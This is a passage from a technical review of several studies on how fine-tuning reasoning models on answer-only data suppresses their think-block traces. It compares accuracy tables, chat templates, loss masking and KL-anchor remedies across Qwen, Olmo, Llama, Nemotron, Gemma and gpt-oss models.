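Some of the measurements by Twist and colleagues fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, Olmo left 0.4% of its traces unfinished on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. After omitted-block training on chemistry, it left 55.1% unfinished, and almost all of those responses had stopped before reaching the length limit. When the training examples instead contained empty blocks, which include closing tags, it left 19.9% unfinished.

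The missing closing tag can't be the whole cause of the early stops. If it were, they should be most common on chemistry questions, which most resemble the training examples, but nearly all the unfinished chemistry responses ran until they hit the length limit. Twist and colleagues also trained Olmo on traces from a teacher model. Nine in ten of those examples had a trace with a closing tag, yet Olmo left 78.9% of its GSM8K traces unfinished, again by stopping early. Twist and colleagues suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may interact badly with supervised fine-tuning, but they have not shown this.

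### Explanations and bare labels

Answer-only datasets differ in how much reasoning the answers contain. A model trained on explanations, like the chemistry answers Twist and colleagues used, can leave its think block empty and still work through the problem after the closing tag.

When the training answers are bare labels such as card_arrival, the model learns to skip the reasoning trace and to write nothing else before the label. Any intermediate step then has to happen in its hidden computation.

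The length of the answer could also affect how fast the model learns to skip thinking. Training software often averages the loss over all the tokens being trained on. The empty block makes up three of the nine tokens in the automatic_top_up example, but it would be only three of about 200 if the answer included a long explanation. This would weaken the training signal for the closing tag relative to the other tokens. But Qwen3-8B still left every think block empty on chemistry questions after Twist and colleagues trained it on explanations with empty blocks.

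### A new default or a lost ability?

A model that closes its think block immediately may still be able to reason. The training changes what it does in the first few tokens, so it may never get far enough to show that ability. When Feng and colleagues' fine-tuned models didn't reason, they closed the block immediately and did not return to reasoning later in the response. The researchers could therefore tell whether a model would reason by generating about 20 tokens instead of a full response.

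They also tested what happens if the model can't take that exit. They prevented the fine-tuned models from closing an empty block during the first 10 tokens, without any further training. These are the scores on MATH500 for three cases where fine-tuning had caused a large drop:

| Model and what it was trained on | Before | After | After, with early closing blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B, Rust programming | 82.8% | 46.4% | 82.4% |
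| OpenThinker 7B, summarizing text | 84.8% | 14.7% | 44.6% |
| Apriel 15B, summarizing text | 96.0% | 83.3% | 94.9% |

After the Rust training, OpenThinker recovered almost its entire score, so it had learned a new default but could still solve these problems. After the summarization training, the same change recovered less than half of the loss. The model may have lost some of its ability, or it may have written only a few words before closing the block, in which case the score would understate what it can still do.

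Feng and colleagues conclude that making a model write something in its think block is not enough to restore all of its earlier performance. On Rust problems, OpenThinker scored 57.3% when it skipped its trace and 43.2% when it had to write one. This may be because it had been trained to write Rust only after an empty block. Across three models and two training tasks, forcing a trace improved the score on the trained task in only one of six cases.

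Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check 100 of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K traces from before the chemistry training and 100 that the model still wrote by itself afterward. GPT-5-mini judged 94% of the earlier traces correct and 92% of the later ones, which suggests that the model reasoned about as well as before when it reasoned at all. But the later sample includes only questions on which the model still wrote a trace, and those may have been the ones where its reasoning was most reliable.

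## How much visible reasoning disappears, and what happens to accuracy

Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions and tested them at regular intervals throughout training to track the loss of reasoning. The models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B, a Qwen2.5 model that NVIDIA had trained on reasoning traces.

The training set contained 2,674 questions with explained answers. The team trained with low-rank adaptation for three passes through the data, or about 2,000 updates of four examples each. They trained every model once with the empty-block format and once with the omitted-block format, then repeated each run with a second random seed. They tested the model every 100 updates, for 20 checkpoints per run, on the same 256 questions from each of three sets: chemistry questions kept out of the training data,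 GSM8K, and EvalPlus, a collection of Python programming problems.

### Better chemistry answers without traces

These are the chemistry results before training and at the last checkpoint, averaged over the two seeds:

| Model | Valid reasoning before | After, empty block | After, omitted block | Accuracy before | After, empty block | After, omitted block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% | 0% | 0% | 28.9% | 54.1% | 52.3% |
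| Nemotron-7B | 73.0% | 0% | 0% | 34.0% | 51.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4% | 70.9% | 0.2% | 32.4% | 43.2% | 54.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 23.8% | 22.9% | 19.9% |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid traces in both formats, while their accuracy rose by 17 to 25 points. With empty blocks, Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning rate had fallen to about 10% after 400 updates, before the model had seen every question once, and it reached zero by update 700.

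Part of the gain in accuracy comes from finishing more reasoning traces. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed to complete its trace on 27% of the chemistry questions and scored zero on them. It answered 39.6% of the rest correctly. If the unfinished questions were no harder than the others, finishing all of them would have raised its score from 28.9% to 39.6%. The remaining rise to 54.1% has to come from something else the training taught, such as chemistry or the kind of answer these questions expect. For Nemotron-7B, the same calculation gives 46.5%, so finishing could account for most of its improvement.

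The models could also still reason outside the think block, as their training answers did, and the valid reasoning rate would not count it.

Llama-R1-8B lost its reasoning traces when the training examples left out the think block, but produced more valid traces than before when the examples included an empty one. After training with empty blocks, the share of its chemistry responses with no detectable trace fell from 42.6% to 14.6%, while 14.5% contained an empty block. On GSM8K, its valid reasoning rate rose from 93.8% to 100%. Valid traces may have increased because every empty-block example contains both think tags, so training on them teaches Llama to use the tags as well as to close the block early.

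The Llama run that lost its reasoning traces scored 11 points higher on chemistry than the run that kept most of its traces. A developer who chose between the two on chemistry accuracy would pick the model that no longer reasons in its think block. Using that model's most accurate checkpoint instead of its last one wouldn't bring the traces back, because accuracy peaked at 59.2% when only 1.4% of responses had a valid trace.

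Olmo-3-7B rarely skipped its reasoning trace, but it often failed to finish one. On chemistry, the share of unfinished traces rose from 16.4% to about 37% with empty blocks and 41% with omitted blocks. The model also learned little chemistry. Its accuracy peaked at 32.0% with empty blocks and 29.3% with omitted blocks, then fell to roughly its starting level or below.

### What the chemistry training did to maths and code

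The damage spread to GSM8K in some runs and not in others:

| Model and training format | Valid reasoning after | Accuracy where reasoning is valid | Overall accuracy after | Overall accuracy before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, empty block | 60.2% | 98.4% | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, omitted block | 96.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| Nemotron-7B, empty block | 99.8% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
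| Nemotron-7B, omitted block | 99.4% | 92.5% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| Llama-R1-8B, empty block | 100% | 70.1% | 70.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama-R1-8B, omitted block | 58.6% | 76.0% | 69.9% | 85.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, empty block | 79.7% | 93.9% | 74.8% | 96.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, omitted block | 44.9% | 92.2% | 41.4% | 96.5% |

Twist and colleagues point out that using a model's default format doesn't reliably preserve its reasoning traces. Qwen's default includes the empty block, while the Olmo and Llama templates omit it. All three models kept more of their GSM8K traces in their non-default format.

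Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 79.5% after training, almost entirely because it left more of its traces unfinished. Unfinished traces, which score zero because they come without a usable answer, rose from 1.6% of responses to 18.2%. The model left its block empty on another 21.7% of the questions, but this did little to lower its accuracy. Responses with valid traces contribute 59.2 points to the overall score (60.2% × 98.4%), so the other 20.3 points must come from responses with empty blocks, which means the model got about 93% of those questions right.

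Unfinished traces also explain most of Olmo's lost accuracy, since it stayed above 92% accurate when it completed a trace. Both models fit the pattern that Twist and colleagues call reasoning-trace collapse, in which a model produces fewer valid traces but its accuracy on those remains steady.

Llama-R1-8B doesn't fit that pattern. Its GSM8K accuracy fell 16 points to 70% in both formats, although it wrote a valid trace for every question in one and for only 59% of them in the other. Since accuracy fell even when every trace was valid, the training must have harmed the model's reasoning or the step from the trace to the answer, and the valid reasoning rate didn't reveal this.

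Valid reasoning rates fell less on programming. On EvalPlus, Llama's rate fell from 91.4% to 68.6% with omitted blocks, but no other run lost more than 11 points.

The questions on which the model keeps reasoning are not a random sample. In one of the Qwen3-8B runs with empty blocks, 152 of the 256 GSM8K questions had both a valid trace and a correct answer at the end. About 147 of those also had both 400 updates earlier. Because the model kept reasoning on mostly the same questions, its 98.4% accuracy with valid traces may not hold for the questions where it stopped.

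### Other learning rates, a larger model and other training data

The chemistry result held up when the seed or the sample of GSM8K questions changed. For Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, final valid reasoning rates differed by at most 6.6 points between the two seeds. Qwen3-8B's rate fell by 34.0 points on the new sample, compared with 38.3 on the original.

Twist and colleagues also halved and doubled the learning rate, using one seed per setting. At the lower rate, the models generally kept their traces longer but learned less chemistry. At the higher rate, they adapted more strongly and lost their traces faster. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B quickly lost their chemistry traces at all three rates. Qwen3-14B, which has nearly twice as many parameters, did the same in both formats while its chemistry accuracy improved.

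To see whether chemistry itself was the problem, they trained Qwen3-8B on 2,674 maths word problems or 2,674 programming tasks instead. With empty blocks, the maths training eliminated the model's traces on GSM8K and chemistry, but left far more of them on programming problems. The programming training reduced traces most clearly on programming problems. Traces tend to disappear first on questions like those in the training data, though the effect can reach other subjects, as it did with chemistry after the maths training.

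This makes the loss easy to miss. A developer who fine-tuned Nemotron-7B on chemistry and then checked its reasoning only on GSM8K would find valid traces in over 99% of responses, even though the model no longer produced any on chemistry.

### From 0% to 100% in another set of models

Feng and colleagues trained their four models with empty blocks on two datasets for different tasks. One contained 6,761 short programming problems in Rust with tested solutions, and the other contained 10,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Their reasoning rate is the share of responses on the target task that have a non-empty trace, and it started at or very near 100% for every model.

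| Model | Reasoning rate after Rust training | Rust score, before → after | Reasoning rate after summary training | Summary score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 0% | 56.9 → 57.3 | 0% | 83.8 → 91.6 |
| Apriel 15B | 33.1% | 62.8 → 63.6 | 35.2% | 95.6 → 94.0 |
| Qwen R1-D 7B | 63.5% | 30.6 → 50.1 | 0.8% | 78.3 → 81.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 46.2 → 50.0 | 100% | 88.9 → 92.4 |

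The Rust score is the percentage of programs that pass their tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the source text.

Scores on the trained task rose in seven of the eight runs, whether or not the model kept its reasoning traces. However, an average score can rise even when one of the measures in it falls. For example, OpenThinker's summaries became much more consistent with their sources (from 49.4 to 86.9) but less relevant (from 89.2 to 83.3).

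Scores fell on other tasks. Feng and colleagues averaged each model's results on a set of graduate-level science questions, a test of instruction-following and MATH500. This average fell in all eight runs, by about 4 points after Rust training and 13 after summary training. Maths accounted for most of the decline, but Apriel's score on the science questions also fell, from 57.6% to 28.3%, after summary training.

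A model that rarely reasons on the target task doesn't necessarily lose much accuracy on other tasks. Qwen R1-D almost never reasoned before summarizing, yet its MATH500 score fell only from 93.8% to 88.2%. The reasoning rate was measured only on the summaries, so the model may have kept reasoning about maths, much as Nemotron-7B did after its chemistry training.

As in the chemistry runs, the reasoning traces disappeared before the models had done most of their learning. In five of the six runs where models lost reasoning, the reasoning rate fell below 90% in the first quarter of training. Feng and colleagues tried stopping training at that point, but in five of the six cases the model did worse on its target task than after full training.

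Olmo kept reasoning in its main runs, where the norm of the weight update, a single number for how far training moved all the weights, was about 14.8. The norm was 167.3 in the trial where its reasoning rate finally dropped. Larger updates may therefore make models more likely to lose their reasoning traces, which would fit the learning-rate effect that Twist and colleagues found. But the size of the update probably doesn't explain the differences between models. On Rust, OpenThinker lost all its reasoning traces after training with the same learning rate, batch size and adapter rank as Olmo, though for five passes instead of three.

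### Why Olmo looks safe in one study and fragile in the other

Olmo kept 100% of its reasoning in one study and as little as 45% of its valid traces in the other, but the two teams counted different things. Feng and colleagues count any trace that isn't empty, including one that breaks off halfway, which Twist and colleagues count as invalid.

Applying the looser rule to Twist and colleagues' figures removes most of the disagreement, because Olmo almost always starts to reason in both teams' data. With empty blocks, which Feng and colleagues also used, 79.7% of Olmo's GSM8K responses had valid traces and 20.3% had unfinished ones, so its reasoning rate would be 100%. On chemistry, the rate would be 98.4% instead of 61.5%.

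The two Olmo models still differ in accuracy, though. Feng and colleagues' Olmo went from 94.0% to 95.2% on MATH500 after Rust training and from 94.6% to 94.2% after summary training, while Twist and colleagues' Olmo fell from 96.5% to 74.8% on the much easier GSM8K. If Feng and colleagues' model had been leaving a fifth of its maths traces unfinished, its score would have dropped sharply.

Neither the length limit nor gentler training seems to explain this. Feng and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens, half as many as Twist and colleagues, which should have left more traces unfinished. Their Rust training used a learning rate five times as high and four times as many examples per update, though it ran for fewer updates (roughly 1,270 compared with 2,000).

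Twist and colleagues used greedy decoding instead of sampling. Greedy decoding can trap a model in repetition, which might explain the chemistry traces that ran until they hit the limit. It is a weaker explanation for the GSM8K traces, which mostly stopped early.

The training data may better explain the unfinished traces. An explanation of a chemistry problem reads much like a reasoning trace, so Olmo may have ended its traces the way its training answers end, without closing the block. A Rust function or a summary of a Reddit post looks nothing like a trace, so training on those would be less likely to have this effect. Nobody has tested this. Training Olmo on all three datasets with the same settings, and counting unfinished traces separately, would show whether the data is responsible.

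### When the task needs steps and when it doesn't

Li and Debnath compared tasks that need reasoning with tasks that may not. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-20b on 900 GSM8K problems, on the 7,800 bank messages with 77 intent labels, and on 8,000 news articles in four categories. Each run made one pass over its dataset with low-rank adaptation, at ten times the learning rate of Twist and colleagues' main experiment. They used training on answers alone as the baseline for four attempts to keep the reasoning.

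Their employer, Crusoe, sells computing power, and the article promotes its service for generating traces. This commercial interest could bias the advice about fixes more than the answer-only results.

An early version of the study cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and the untuned Qwen model scored about 74% on GSM8K. With enough room to finish, it scored 96.5%. For the final results, the researchers raised the limit for each model and task, aiming to have fewer than 2% of responses reach it.

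After answer-only training on the GSM8K problems, none of the three models produced a single valid trace on the maths tests. Their scores fell as follows:

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 96.5 → 34.5 | 93.5 → 63.3 | 78.3 → 24.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.5 → 67.0 | 92.5 → 89.0 | 84.3 → 34.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.5 → 31.7 | 92.5 → 74.3 | 77.7 → 19.2 |

This took only about 113 updates, with 900 examples and eight per update. The models got worse at the kind of problem they had just trained on, even though every training example had a correct answer.

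Accuracy fell more on problems that take more work. The models lost the least on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems with altered wording, and far more on the competition problems of MATH-500. Gemma, by far the largest of the three models, dropped only 3.5 points on SVAMP. A large model can apparently solve a short problem without writing out its reasoning, but not a long one.

These losses seem to conflict with the result for Qwen3-8B, which got about 93% of GSM8K questions right when it left its think block empty. The difference is probably due to the training answers, which included explanations for Qwen3-8B but only final answers for Li and Debnath's models. Qwen3-8B is also larger, and it may have skipped its trace mainly on easy questions. An empty think block is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses unless one also knows what the model writes after it.

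The classification tasks gave nearly the opposite result. In this table, "same labels" means that the model trained on every category, and the other columns give scores for categories missing from its training data:

| Model | Bank messages, same labels | Bank messages, new labels | News, same labels | News, technology new | News, world news new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 69.3 → 93.3 | 72.0 → 68.7 | 86.3 → 92.3 | 65.0 → 42.0 | 89.0 → 84.3 |
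| Gemma-4-31B | 83.7 → 93.7 | 80.7 → 80.8 | 88.3 → 90.7 | 65.3 → 38.0 | 92.3 → 87.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.7 → 95.3 | 84.7 → 83.2 | 86.0 → 91.0 | 55.0 → 45.0 | 90.0 → 86.7 |

With a fixed set of labels, answer-only training improved every model, and Qwen gained 24 points on the bank messages. When Li and Debnath trained on 60 of the 77 intents and tested on the rest, the gain disappeared. Qwen scored slightly below the untuned model, but its score varied by about 2.4 points across three seeds, so the banking data shows more clearly that the gain was lost than that training made the model worse.

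Fine-tuning did lower scores on the news articles, and the size of the drop depended heavily on which category was left out of the training data. Models fine-tuned without technology stories scored 10 to 27 points below their untuned versions on that category, while those fine-tuned without world news scored 3 to 5 points below on world news.

The loss of reasoning may not fully explain the trouble with new labels, because training on a limited list of labels makes those labels more likely whether or not the model reasons first.

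How much accuracy the model loses depends on the type of task, which determines both what the training adds and what it takes away. The untuned Qwen model already solved 96.5% of the GSM8K problems by writing out intermediate results and building on them. Training on 900 more answers could teach it very little, and learning to skip the reasoning trace took away the method it used to solve the problems.

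In the banking task, the model lacked information that it could not get by reasoning. Two of the labels are card_payment_fee_charged and transaction_fee_charged, and only the bank's own records show which messages belong under which. The training examples supplied the bank's labeling conventions, and the visible reasoning that the model stopped writing had contributed little.

In an earlier version of the study, which used harder maths problems in place of GSM8K, Li and Debnath tested this by forcing untuned models to answer without reasoning. Gemma lost 45.7 points on maths and only 1.0 on the bank messages. Qwen lost 7.3 points on the bank messages, but it refused to answer the maths problems, so its 80-point drop there doesn't measure its ability. Li and Debnath note that these results agree with a 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which found that prompting models to reason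 step by step brings large gains in maths and symbolic problems and much smaller ones elsewhere.

### Turning thinking on after answer-only training

A user can fine-tune a hybrid model on direct answers and later turn on its thinking mode. Two studies tried this, and the models failed in different ways.

In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a description of a steel-framed building and rank its stories by how far each would shift sideways under load. The training answers contained only the rankings. On buildings taller than any in the training data, the model's accuracy at identifying the story that shifts most rose from 25% to 86%. But when the researchers asked a model trained this way to think first, every response hit the token limit before the think block closed.

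The failure makes sense because none of the training examples gave the model practice at ending a trace. The length limit may also have contributed. Li and colleagues capped responses at 768 tokens in later reinforcement learning with thinking turned on. If they used a similar cap for this test, even an untuned Qwen3-8B might often have reached it before finishing.

Training the model on 4,000 short, automatically generated rationales of about 170 tokens each got it to close its thinking block again. It also lowered the model's accuracy with thinking off from 74.7% to 67.3% on a harder set of buildings. After this training, turning thinking on produced a readable trace but made no significant difference to accuracy on this task.

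In the other study, the reasoning trace was empty. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to judge maths tutors' replies. For instance, the model had to answer "Yes", "No" or "To some extent" when asked whether a tutor had identified the student's mistake. They scored it with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of each label's cases that a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label.

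With thinking off, fine-tuning raised the score for identifying mistakes from 0.62 to 0.72. With thinking on, the fine-tuned model scored 0.22, and its scores for the other three tutoring skills also dropped, to between 0.24 and 0.29. Bhalerao and colleagues inspected the responses and found an empty reasoning trace followed by a free-form solution to the student's maths problem, with no label. The untuned model failed to give a readable label only 1–2% of the time with thinking on, so thinking mode alone did not cause the problem.

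The researchers rule out a lack of space because they allowed 1,024 tokens for thinking. But their description of the method mentions a limit of 64 new tokens per response. If that limit applied here, it could have cut off a solution before the model reached a label, but it wouldn't explain why the trace was empty.

Adding 1,000 synthetic examples to the training set of about 2,000 brought the score back to 0.72, and every response then contained a readable label. It is unclear why a moderate amount of extra data helped so much. The recovery shows that the model had returned to the required answer format, but the new examples contained only tutor replies and labels, with no reasoning traces, so the model may still have been leaving its think block empty.

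## Leaving the empty think block out of the loss

A developer whose data contains no reasoning can leave the data alone and mask the empty think block out of the loss, so that the examples no longer train the model to write one. Twist and colleagues found that this preserved most reasoning traces in some models. Li and Debnath found that masking alone brought back either no traces or worthless ones.

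### One example under four schemes

This is the bank message with the label automatic_top_up, in the order Qwen's template writes it. "Yes" means the token counts in the loss.

| Tokens | Full loss | Masked think block | Response-only | Whole assistant turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's turn, with its markers | yes | yes | no | no |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | yes | yes | no | no |
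| Opening think tag | yes | no | no | yes |
| Blank line | yes | no | no | yes |
| Closing think tag | yes | no | no | yes |
| Second blank line | yes | varies | varies | yes |
| The label (four tokens) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Marker that ends the turn | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Twist and colleagues use "response-only" to mean training on the final answer alone. Developers often use the same phrase for training on the whole assistant turn, which keeps the empty think block in the loss.

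The two masked schemes differ only in whether the model also learns to predict the user's question. ThinkPack, the library that Twist and colleagues wrote for their experiments, keeps the question in the loss unless the developer masks it separately.

### What masking removes and what it leaves

A masked closing tag contributes nothing to the gradient, however low a probability the model assigned it. The example then closely resembles a Qwen3 prompt with thinking turned off. Ideally, the model would learn how to answer after an empty block and behave as before everywhere else.

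The trouble is that the model uses the same weights at every position. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. When a label token contributes to the loss, one step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, and this also changes the layer's output for any other input $x'$:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, x^\top, \qquad \Delta W\, x' = -\eta\,(x \cdot x')\, g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The side effect grows with the dot product $x \cdot x'$, which measures how much the two inputs overlap. Both at the start of its turn and after the empty block, the model has read the same question and is about to begin writing. If its internal states at these two points are similar, learning to write the label after the block also makes the label more likely at the start of the turn, where a trace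 would normally begin.

Low-rank adaptation and modern optimisers change the size of these updates, but they don't remove the overlap. Experiments are needed to measure how much the lesson spreads.

### Where masking kept the traces

Twist and colleagues repeated their chemistry training with both masks, using the same four models, settings and empty-block examples. These are the valid reasoning rates at the end of training:

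| Model | Chemistry, no mask | Chemistry, masked block | Chemistry, response-only | GSM8K, no mask | GSM8K, masked block | GSM8K, response-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 60.2% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | 75.4% | 82.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 70.9% | 61.7% | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 61.5% | 61.9% | 71.3% | 79.7% | 69.3% | 52.5% |

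On programming problems, all eight masked runs produced valid traces in about 90% of responses or more.

With a mask, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B almost never left a think block empty on chemistry questions, so directly rewarding the empty block must have caused most of the earlier loss of reasoning. Qwen3-8B also kept its maths accuracy, scoring 96.5% on GSM8K with either mask and 79.5% without one.

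The masked models scored lower on chemistry, though. Qwen3-8B reached 42.8% with the masked block and 45.1% with response-only training, against 54.1% with no mask. Most of this difference comes from the 16–18% of chemistry traces that the masked models still failed to finish, which earned no credit. When they did finish, they were right 52.5% and 54.1% of the time, about as often as the unmasked model, though the questions they finished may have been easier. For Nemotron-7B, response-only training nearly closed the gap, scoring 50.0% against 51.4% with no mask.

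Masking is less clearly a success for Llama-R1-8B. When trained on the same examples, all containing an empty block, the model kept more valid traces without masking than in either masked run. Twist and colleagues instead compare the masked runs with training in the model's default format, which omits the block and left almost no chemistry traces. Masking cut empty blocks from 14.5% of responses to about 1% or less, but responses with no detectable trace rose from 14.6% to 37.1% in one masked run and 44.9% in the other, close to the 42.6% measured before any training. Masking therefore seems to have left Llama's use of the tags roughly unchanged, while training on unmasked tags gave it practice in writing them.

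Masking also did not stop Llama from getting worse at maths. Its GSM8K score fell from 85.9% before training to 71.7% and 77.5%, even though at least 99% of its responses had valid traces.

Olmo-3-7B's main problem was unfinished traces, and a mask that hides the closing tag gives the model no training in finishing them. That would explain why both masks produced fewer valid GSM8K traces than no mask. It doesn't explain the gap between the masks, which differ only in whether the model is also trained to predict the questions. With the questions included, 69% of traces were valid, against 53% with response-only training. On chemistry, response-only training gave more valid traces and better accuracy, 31.8% against 20.7%. Twist and colleagues don't explain this reversal.

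Valid reasoning rates stayed high in most further tests of masking, which used Qwen3-14B with the chemistry data and Qwen3-8B with maths or programming data. Each test used a single seed. The evidence for masking is therefore strongest in the Qwen3 models and Nemotron-7B, which was built on an earlier Qwen model.

### Traces that only repeat the answer

Li and Debnath got a very different result with Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They trained it on the 900 GSM8K problems with the empty block masked, and its valid reasoning rate was still zero. It solved 32.8% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 34.5% when they trained it without the mask and 96.5% before training. The difference between the two fine-tuned scores is within the variation across seeds.

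With masking, 99.4% of responses to the bank messages had valid traces, but when Li and Debnath read the responses, they found that 99.7% of the traces merely restated the answer, which they call an echo. In a typical response, the think block contained only the label unable_to_verify_identity, and the answer repeated it.

An echo trace passes every structural test but contains no steps, and the model's answer is already fixed before it writes the first word.

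The shared weights are a plausible explanation. If training has made the label a likely way to begin a turn, Qwen3-4B-Thinking would write it inside the think block that its template has already opened. It would then close the block, as it tends to do, and write the label again, because the label follows a closing tag in its training examples.

This account doesn't cover the maths result. If the model had written a number in the block, closed it and repeated the number, the trace would have counted as valid. The model must have closed the block at once or stopped without closing it, and Li and Debnath don't report which.

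Echo traces also came with misleading signs of success. In one run on the news articles, Li and Debnath left the technology stories out of training. The masked Qwen model scored 95.0% on the categories it had trained on, the best such result in their study, and 36.0% on technology, the worst. It also had the best loss curve. A developer who looked only at loss, accuracy on the trained categories and valid reasoning rate would have picked it.

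Li and Debnath suggest that the recovery in Twist and colleagues' experiments means less than it seems to, because their own masked model reproduced it with echoes. However, they didn't examine Twist and colleagues' outputs, and two details are evidence against echoes there. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B left 16–25% of their masked chemistry traces unfinished, close to the 27% before training, which would be strange if they wrote only a short answer in the block. The training answers in those experiments were also explanations, so a trace that copied one would still contain some chemistry.

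Twist and colleagues had a judge model check the quality of some traces, but those came from a run without a mask. Measuring the echo rate in the masked runs would settle the point without new training.

### Holding the model near its starting point

A mask doesn't stop the answer tokens from changing the model's default, so Li and Debnath combined it with a KL anchor. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Added to the masked loss in its usual form, the penalty is

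$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}) \;+\; \beta \sum_t \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid s_{<t}) \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid s_{<t})}{p_0(v \mid s_{<t})}$$

The second sum covers every possible next token $v$. The original model's probabilities are $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two models' probabilities match.

The invented model from earlier starts out closing its block immediately with a probability of 0.001. If fine-tuning raises this to 0.01, the penalty at that position is only 0.014 nats. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.5, the penalty is about 2.8 nats, so the anchor penalizes a slight drift very little and a change of default heavily.

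With low-rank adaptation, the anchor needs fairly little extra memory, because the software can recover the original model by switching off the trained correction instead of storing a second copy. Li and Debnath describe the penalty in words but don't give $\beta$ or say whether the penalty covers the masked positions. The coverage matters because the model decides whether to skip its trace at one of those positions.

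With the mask and the anchor together, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 96.0% on GSM8K and produced valid traces in 99% of responses. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it scored 77.9%, compared with 78.3% before training.

The model still learned with the anchor in place. Its accuracy on the bank messages rose from 69.3% to 89.0%, though training without a mask or anchor raised it to 93.3%. The maths scores alone could not show this, because they would look much the same if the anchor had prevented the model from learning anything. The model's traces on the bank messages were not echoes, although tests in which Li and Debnath altered the traces suggest that its answers barely depended on them.

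### One recipe, three interventions

Li and Debnath applied the same setting to all three of their models, but the chat templates gave the mask different things to remove:

| Model | What the mask removed | GSM8K before | Answers alone | Mask and anchor | Valid reasoning with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | The empty think block | 96.5% | 34.5% | 96.0% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-20b | The header for the "final" channel | 90.5% | 31.7% | 95.5% | 100% |
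| Gemma-4-31B | Nothing | 90.5% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 30% |

Gemma's examples contain no think block, so Gemma trained with the anchor alone. Its GSM8K score varied by 7.8 points between seeds, compared with 0.5 for the other models.

For gpt-oss, the software reported that it had masked something in 100% of examples. Li and Debnath warn that this figure proves little, because the masked text was a channel header. But gpt-oss skips its reasoning by writing that header first, so in both models the mask removed the reward for skipping the reasoning. This may be why such different-looking masks had the same effect.

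In Gemma's case, the choice between reasoning and answering comes at the first token of the answer. The loss on that token pushes the model to answer immediately while the anchor counteracts that push, and the 30% may reflect these opposing effects. Google's advice to add an empty block to the training prompts of larger Gemma models would let a developer avoid this conflict, but Li and Debnath didn't try it.

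The anchor helped even on its own. Gemma scored 59.7% on MATH-500 with it and 34.4% without it. On news about technology, a category missing from the training data, Gemma scored 65.3% with the anchor, the same as before training, compared with 38.0% after training on answers alone.

Li and Debnath conclude that neither the mask nor the anchor works by itself. They compared two versions of the same Qwen model for the mask, but their evidence on the anchor comes from Gemma, which has a different template and nearly eight times as many parameters. Training Qwen3-4B-Thinking with the anchor and no mask would directly test whether the anchor works by itself.

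### Why the two teams disagree

Both teams masked an empty block in a Qwen3 model, yet one kept most of its traces and the other kept none worth having. Their experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Twist and colleagues | Li and Debnath |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
| Training answers | An explanation, then the answer | A bare number or label |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
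| Updates | About 2,000 | About 113 on maths, 980 on bank messages |
| Adapter scale ($\alpha/r$) | 1 | 2 |

The most obvious possible explanation is the tenfold difference in learning rate. Twist and colleagues found that models lost their traces faster at higher rates, but they tested nothing above 0.00002 and made that comparison only without masks. Li and Debnath's rate is more typical, since Hugging Face suggests about 0.0001 for training adapters.

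The number of updates weakens this explanation. Both teams used the AdamW optimiser, which changes each trained weight by very roughly the learning rate at every update. Multiplying the rate by the number of updates gives 0.02 for Twist and colleagues and 0.011 for Li and Debnath's maths run. With or without doubling the second figure to account for the adapter scale, the totals are close enough that the two runs could have changed the model by similar amounts. A few large updates may still do harm that many small ones don't, so the learning rate remains a possible cause.

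Bare answers look like a stronger candidate. If the style of the training answers spreads to the start of the turn, a model trained on bare labels will begin with a label, as Li and Debnath saw on the bank messages. A model trained on explanations will instead begin by explaining, which is valid reasoning inside a think block and may help with the problem. Nearly all of the loss in Li and Debnath's examples also falls on tokens that teach the model to answer immediately, whereas an explanation spreads the loss over many other words.

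The models differ too. Qwen3-8B already had a no-think mode, so it could learn the new answers as part of that mode. Qwen3-4B-Thinking only has a thinking mode, so an answer after an empty think block is unusual for it. But masking doesn't need a no-think mode to preserve reasoning traces, because it also preserved most of them in Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA trained on reasoning traces.

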